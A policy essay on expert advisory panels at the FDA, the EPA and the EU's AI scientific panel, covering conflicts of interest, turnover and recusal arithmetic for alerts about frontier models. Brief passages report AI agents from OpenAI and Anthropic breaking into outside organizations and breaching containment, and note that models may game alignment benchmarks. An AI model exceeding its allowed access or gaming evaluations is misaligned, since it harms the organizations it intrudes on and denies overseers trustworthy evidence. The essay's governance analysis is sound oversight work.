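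A July 2026 FDA panel meeting on peptides, short chains of amino acids, may be another case of a panel giving officials cover. The panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, despite little substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial. In *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, Fidler (2026) called the result a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS. If officials had already decided, a conflicted panel would not have changed their decision, but it could still have made a weakly supported policy look scientific.

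Panels can also act as a check on an agency's staff, who have to defend their analysis to outsiders. At the aducanumab meeting, the FDA's clinical staff favored the drug, but its statistical reviewer did not think the trials showed that it worked. The committee's vote supported the reviewer and made the dispute inside the agency much harder to ignore. A panel can do this well even if the agency rejects its advice, because the public can then ask why.

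Who sits on a panel matters for different reasons under each theory. If an agency wants expertise, the main question is whether a rule on conflicts or terms makes the advice more accurate. If it wants cover for its decisions, members need to look independent, and a hidden tie may not make the panel less useful until it becomes public. A panel meant to check the agency needs independence from the agency as well as from companies. Secure terms would matter a great deal for such a panel, because officials could otherwise remove the members who found their mistakes.

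### The EPA's duty to explain

The Clean Air Act makes it harder for the EPA to ignore its air pollution committee, CASAC. When the agency proposes a limit on a pollutant, it must summarize the committee's relevant recommendations and explain any important differences between them and the proposal. The explanation becomes part of the record that a court can review.

This requirement helped change a limit on soot. In 2006 the EPA kept the annual limit at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, although CASAC had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that the agency had not adequately explained why 15 protected public health, and sent the limit back for reconsideration. The EPA lowered it to 12 in 2012.

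An agency that has to explain why it rejects its panel's advice can still reject it. In 2008 the EPA set the limit for ozone at 75 parts per billion, although CASAC had recommended 60 to 70. The same court upheld the health-based limit in 2013, partly because CASAC had not made clear how much of its recommendation was a scientific conclusion and how much was a policy judgment. When a panel separates the two, the agency has less room to dismiss its science as politics. In 2024 the EPA again went against most of CASAC's members, keeping the 24-hour limit on soot at 35 micrograms per cubic meter instead of lowering it to between 25 and 30.

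The duty to explain may also give officials a reason to dismiss committee members or change who is eligible to serve. An Administrator who wants a looser limit than the committee recommends can write a justification that might fail in court, or can appoint a new committee that recommends the looser limit, so that there is no departure to explain. A strong duty to explain therefore works best when officials cannot easily replace the panel.

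### Whether conflicts or turnover reduce deference

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the FDA gives less weight to advice from members with financial ties, as an agency reasonably might. They found no association between committees' conflicts of interest and disagreement with the FDA. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's second report also found no significant effect.

BioWorld notes that the 2007 law limiting conflicts may explain the result, because few members had conflicts during most of the period Zhang and colleagues studied. If 5% of their 376 meetings had a conflicted member, that would be about 19 meetings, and at the average rate the FDA would have disagreed with about four of the recommendations. The study could then have detected only a very large effect. It also measured agreement, so it would have missed cases where the FDA privately discounted a conflicted member's opinion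 but made the same decision for other reasons.

No published study appears to test whether turnover makes an agency less likely to follow its panel. Chaudhry and colleagues came closest by comparing temporary and permanent members of FDA committees. In 18 of the 88 decisions they studied, the FDA's action matched the majority view of only one of the two groups, and it sided with the temporary members in 12 of those. If the FDA were equally likely to side with either group, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time. Temporary members may also have more relevant expertise, so even a clear result would not isolate the effect of being new.

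Turnover could make officials less likely to follow a panel's advice if they trust members they know, or if experienced members write more persuasive advice. It could also increase agreement if officials choose newcomers who share their views. The EPA's 2020 decision on soot fits that possibility, because the agency accepted the advice of a committee that the same administration had appointed. A good test would separate members who left on schedule from those officials removed, since the two kinds of turnover could have opposite effects.

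### The EU panel since October 2026

The European Commission has considerable control over what the EU's AI panel does. It chooses who works on each task, and the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only with the agreement of a secretariat run partly by the AI Office. But members can prepare alerts and do other work on their own initiative, without pay. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organize a hearing on a specific topic, where companies and other stakeholders give evidence. The secretariat must publish the conclusions.

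The AI Office has two weeks to decide on a qualified alert, but it can delay the deadline by asking the panel for more information. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents EU countries. Three panel members then advise on the measures.

If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The European Commission's regulation does not require it to give reasons, although it must do so when it refuses the panel's request for information from a company. The regulation requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, with exceptions for trade secrets, confidential business information and the EU's strategic interests, but does not expressly mention alerts. Outsiders might therefore never learn that the AI Office had rejected a warning. Such a decision would be much easier to judge if the AI Office had to explain it publicly, as the EPA must,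 with confidential details removed.

The panel's first chance to influence enforcement came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, in a similar incident, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. According to the Commission, they discussed loss of control over models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones.

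That same afternoon, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission was asking both companies for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The timing suggests that officials had decided to question the companies by the day of the meeting.

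The panel contributed questions to the requests. The European Commission said in November that it had asked the companies about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. It did not identify which questions came from the panel. The panel's advice could have made a large difference if members suggested asking about every breach when officials had planned to ask only about the known ones, but it made very little if members only reworded questions that staff had already drafted. Publishing the draft questions alongside the final ones would show which happened, although officials might have to remove confidential details.

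It is also unclear whether the members will see the answers. The regulation lets three of them read documents that the Commission obtains at the panel's request, but the AI Office, not the panel, made these requests. Members may have helped write questions without being able to judge whether the companies answered them well.

At the panel's meeting on 23 November, the AI Office explained which of its priorities needed scientific input and invited members to propose topics to discuss with it. The members began planning work on model evaluation, cyber risks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission did not mention any qualified alert in its account of the panel's work.

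The theory that panels add expertise fits this panel better than it fits the FDA's committees. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the Office may well need outside help with subjects such as biological weapons. A public meeting between a senior politician and 60 independent scientists also makes enforcement look better founded, so the Commission may value the panel for that as well as for its expertise.

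The Commission's next decision will be a poor test of whether it defers to its panel, because it could accept all of the panel's scientific advice and still decide on legal grounds not to investigate. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies. Under the AI Act, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. The panel can advise on whether the companies' precautions were adequate, but how far the exemption extends is a question for lawyers.

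## Whether the evidence carries over to frontier AI

Most of the evidence on conflicts and turnover comes from committees that judge medicines or air pollution, where regulators have used much the same methods for decades. Frontier AI differs in several ways that affect the rules for panel members. Some make a conflict of interest more dangerous, while others mean that a panel loses more by excluding people who have one.

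### Few companies and large shareholdings

Only a few companies build frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. With so few competitors, an expert with ties to one company also has an interest in unfavorable findings about the others.

A member of the EU panel might own shares in one developer while the panel considers an alert about a rival's model. The shares may rise if the alert concerns a flaw in that model alone, because customers may switch, but they may fall if it concerns a training method that every developer uses. The member could therefore have a financial reason to support the first alert and oppose the second. Recusing members only when the panel is reviewing a company they have a stake in would miss this conflict. Disclosure would help more if it included the company's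 name and the size of the stake, because readers could then work out which decision would benefit the member.

Ties to several developers may partly cancel out, given Pham-Kanter's lower estimate for FDA members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. But they can also make an expert reluctant to compare the companies. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators wrote that they had tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies", which a regulator would want when deciding which developer to investigate first.

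Shares are a bigger worry than they were at the FDA, because a former employee of a frontier developer could own far more than the typical FDA adviser with a conflict. If the holding is worth $2 million and an alert lowers the share price by 1%, the member loses $20,000, which is more than the median shareholding in the Searle data. The weak results for FDA members with small holdings therefore provide little evidence about such a member. Excluding large shareholders is easier to justify than excluding consultants, and the panel need not lose any expertise if the member can sell the shares. Rotation reduces this conflict much less, because a member can keep shares for a whole term.

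Developers' own standards on shareholding can be strict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the company under evaluation as one requirement for independence. Article 10 of the EU regulation does not mention shares.

### Evidence that the developer controls

A drug's sponsor runs most of the trials of its own product, but it needs the FDA's approval before it can sell the drug, so withholding data is risky. An AI developer does not need the EU panel's approval to release a model, so it has less to lose by withholding evidence.

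Much can stay hidden even when a company cooperates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment lasted about eleven weeks and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times.

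Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, but other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on evidence that the public cannot see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

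Anthropic's reason is plausible, since rivals would want to know how a competitor doubled its rate of progress, and faster progress may itself be dangerous. But an outsider cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or only the company. Anthropic cited both concerns in its October statement, saying that some of the information it withheld could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

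Differences between the public and private evidence can affect a judgment of risk. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

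Sixty experts with no ties to any company could not have discovered this from the public report. When developers control the evidence, rules about members' finances do not address a large source of distortion, and people who have seen inside a company become harder to replace. The EU panel can request documents through the Commission, which addresses the problem more directly, although only three members may read them.

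### The need for access next time

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept access to models and free tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers charge for use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all concerned Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, that anyone can download.

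Even unpaid evaluators have a reason to avoid offending a company if they will need access again next year. METR described this effect on its own work in the *Frontier Risk Report*. None of the four companies could veto the report, but each could withdraw from the pilot without the public knowing until it approved the use of its information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced this arrangement and made it slower to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

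METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping weak and irrelevant claims is ordinary editing. But METR might have been less strict about an equally weak claim that made a company look good. The report does not settle whether it would have been, but it gives an unusually frank account of a pressure that no ordinary declaration of interests would reveal.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough to be one. It cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as well as the free tokens METR receives and Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement. It also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND program financed by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone meant the money to reach METR. METR's dependence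 on access is more worrying than this funding link, because a company can stop cooperating with an evaluator directly, whereas the funders would have to exert influence through two other organizations.

METR's record also includes evidence against the charge. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the size and framing of the staff survey behind it. Anthropic later gave METR more access, including workspace and internal tools for six METR employees. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

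This is only one company's response to criticism. Anthropic had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment, so removing a critic would have embarrassed the company. It might respond differently to a finding that threatened to stop a major release.

The same pressure can reach public bodies, because METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Excluding everyone who depends on access would remove many of the people who have studied unreleased models. Requiring disclosure would lose less of this expertise, but a useful declaration would describe the access agreement and who can end it, as well as any financial ties. Rotating panel seats would not remove the dependence, because an evaluator's employer still needs access after the evaluator leaves the panel.

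### No later test of who was right

Researchers could partly check the FDA committees' judgments against later drug withdrawals and safety warnings, but judgments about loss of control over AI have no comparable follow-up. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to test whether models behave as intended, but training may have taught the models to game the benchmarks.

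Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is also a slow way to find out which experts were right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. A year without one is 99% likely on the first estimate and 90% likely on the second, so it favors the first by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.90). Reaching ten to one would take 25 such years, and by then nobody would be using today's models. Warnings can also make the outcome harder to interpret, because if a developer fixes its model after an alert, the absence of harm does not show that the alert was a false alarm.

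Panel members' records are unlikely to reveal a bias later, which strengthens the case for checking their ties in advance. But this also makes it difficult to tell whether the replacements for excluded experts are doing worse, so it is hard to prove how much expertise a panel loses through exclusion.

Near-term predictions of limited scope are easier to score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate. A panel could ask its members for such numerical forecasts and, a year later, compare the accuracy of members with and without ties. This would test their judgment better than most of the FDA studies did, because those studies could compare votes but had no direct measure of who was right.

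### Knowledge that ages during a term

METR measures AI progress partly by a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks the model can complete. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At that rate, they would grow a hundredfold during one two-year term on the EU panel. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's assessment of Anthropic, which used a different measure, found that progress had sped up.

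Some of what members know goes out of date more slowly. A statistician who can recognize a badly designed test in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028. Practical knowledge of how the newest models behave, and which safeguards they can get around, probably ages much faster.

Long waiting periods between working in industry and joining a panel would be a bigger drawback for frontier AI than for medicines. A rule that barred anyone who had worked for a developer in the past two years would exclude most people with firsthand experience of training the current models. Frequent rotation would bring in more current knowledge only if the new members had recently worked with frontier models, and many people with that experience have ties to developers.

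The expertise on the EU's reserve list can also become outdated. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so an expert who joined from the list in early 2028 would have applied more than two years earlier. The Commission requires updated declarations of interest before appointment, but the regulation does not require a new check of expertise. The Commission can open a new call when necessary, which would take longer than appointing from the list but might find someone who knew the latest models.

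### Strong beliefs about catastrophe

Experts on AI risk often start with very different beliefs about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose one panel member thinks a new model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and another thinks the chance is 50%. Both then see test results that are ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, multiplies each member's odds by ten. The first estimate rises to about 9% and the second to about 91%.

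Two panel members could vote in opposite ways even if both interpreted the results correctly and neither had a financial interest. This would make differences between the votes of members with and without ties even harder to interpret than at the FDA, especially if people's beliefs about the danger also influence whom they work for.

Excluding either group could shift the panel's starting point, much as the EPA's ban on grant holders could shift a committee's view of soot. Officials could cause such a shift deliberately by choosing what counts as a tie. If members disclosed their prior estimates, readers could see how much of a disagreement came from the new evidence. Rotation would help only if officials chose newcomers with a similar range of views. Otherwise, the panel's advice might change only because its members had changed.

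Evidence can still change strong beliefs. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, but it reported one. Mowshowitz, who already expected rapid progress and thought it could well end in disaster, was not surprised and made only minor changes to his forecasts.

### Recusal and the majority for an alert

Recusal hinders a qualified alert more if recused members still count towards the total. Suppose ten of the EU panel's 60 members recuse themselves. An alert then needs 31 votes from the other 50 if the ten still count, but only 26 if they do not.

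The table shows how much this could matter if each voting member independently had a 60% chance of supporting the alert. Real members influence one another, so the percentages in the last column are only illustrative.

| | Votes needed | Share of voting members | Chance that the alert passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recused | 31 of 60 | 52% | 93% |
| Ten recused but still counted | 31 of 50 | 62% | 45% |
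| Ten recused and not counted | 26 of 50 | 52% | 90% |

Under the regulation's plain wording, the number stays at 31, but the panel may add more specific procedures. Its rules of procedure must cover voting, and the European Commission must publish them. The Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to the members' declarations but doesn't mention rules of procedure, so it is still unclear whether recused members count.

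A silence procedure, which treats silence as agreement, could have the opposite effect, because a recused member who said nothing might count in favor of the alert. The rules would need to address recusal explicitly to avoid both results.

Recusal would also make it harder to request company documents. A rapporteur needs authorization from 20 members, a third of the panel. If ten members were recused but still counted toward the panel's size, those 20 would have to come from the remaining 50, or 40% of them.

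### One alert under four designs

Suppose the panel is considering an alert about one developer's model. Four members have ties to that developer and six have ties to its rivals. The panel could handle these ten members in four ways.

| Design | Members who vote | Votes needed if recused members count | Votes needed if they do not | What the design depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude anyone with a tie and appoint replacements | 60 | 31 (52%) | 31 (52%) | The replacements are nearly as good |
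| Recuse by company | 56 | 31 (55%) | 29 (52%) | Ties to rivals do little harm |
| Hear all ten as witnesses without a vote | 50 | 31 (62%) | 26 (52%) | Bias works mainly through votes |
| Let all ten take part and disclose their ties | 60 | 31 (52%) | 31 (52%) | Ties have little effect, or the AI Office can allow for them |

Exclusion avoids the problem with the majority, because the ten are replaced by members who can vote. It would need a broader rule than Article 10, which does not cover every tie. It depends most on the premise that a remedy's benefits outweigh the loss of expertise. That is plausible if the ten are shareholders whose technical knowledge many other people have. It is much less plausible if they include the only members who have tested unreleased models, especially since the bias and noise model suggests that a weaker replacement harms a small team most.

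Recusing only the members with ties to the company under review keeps more of the panel's expertise, but it assumes that ties to rival companies do not distort judgment. The FDA studies cannot settle whether that is true in an industry with so few rivals. If the six members with ties to rivals all supported the alert regardless of the evidence, it would need only 25 votes from the 50 members without ties, assuming that recused members still counted toward the total.

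Witnesses without a vote can share what they know, and the EU panel already has a procedure for hearing stakeholders. This design works if the main danger is a biased vote, but not if a respected witness persuades members who lack the knowledge to object. The Commission must publish who took part in a hearing and what it concluded, which makes hearings a poor place to discuss a company's confidential test results. If the ten who cannot vote still count when the majority is calculated, the alert needs support from 62% of the voting members.

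Full participation with disclosure keeps every member's expertise and vote. It makes sense if ties distort judgment very little, or if the AI Office can correct for the distortion before acting. The laboratory studies of disclosure give little reason to expect such a correction, and the AI Office could not attempt one without knowing how each member voted. If all ten members with ties opposed the alert regardless of the evidence, it would need 31 votes from the other 50. It would need the same 31 votes if the ten were recused but still counted as members, so that form of recusal would protect the developer as much as ten guaranteed votes against the alert.
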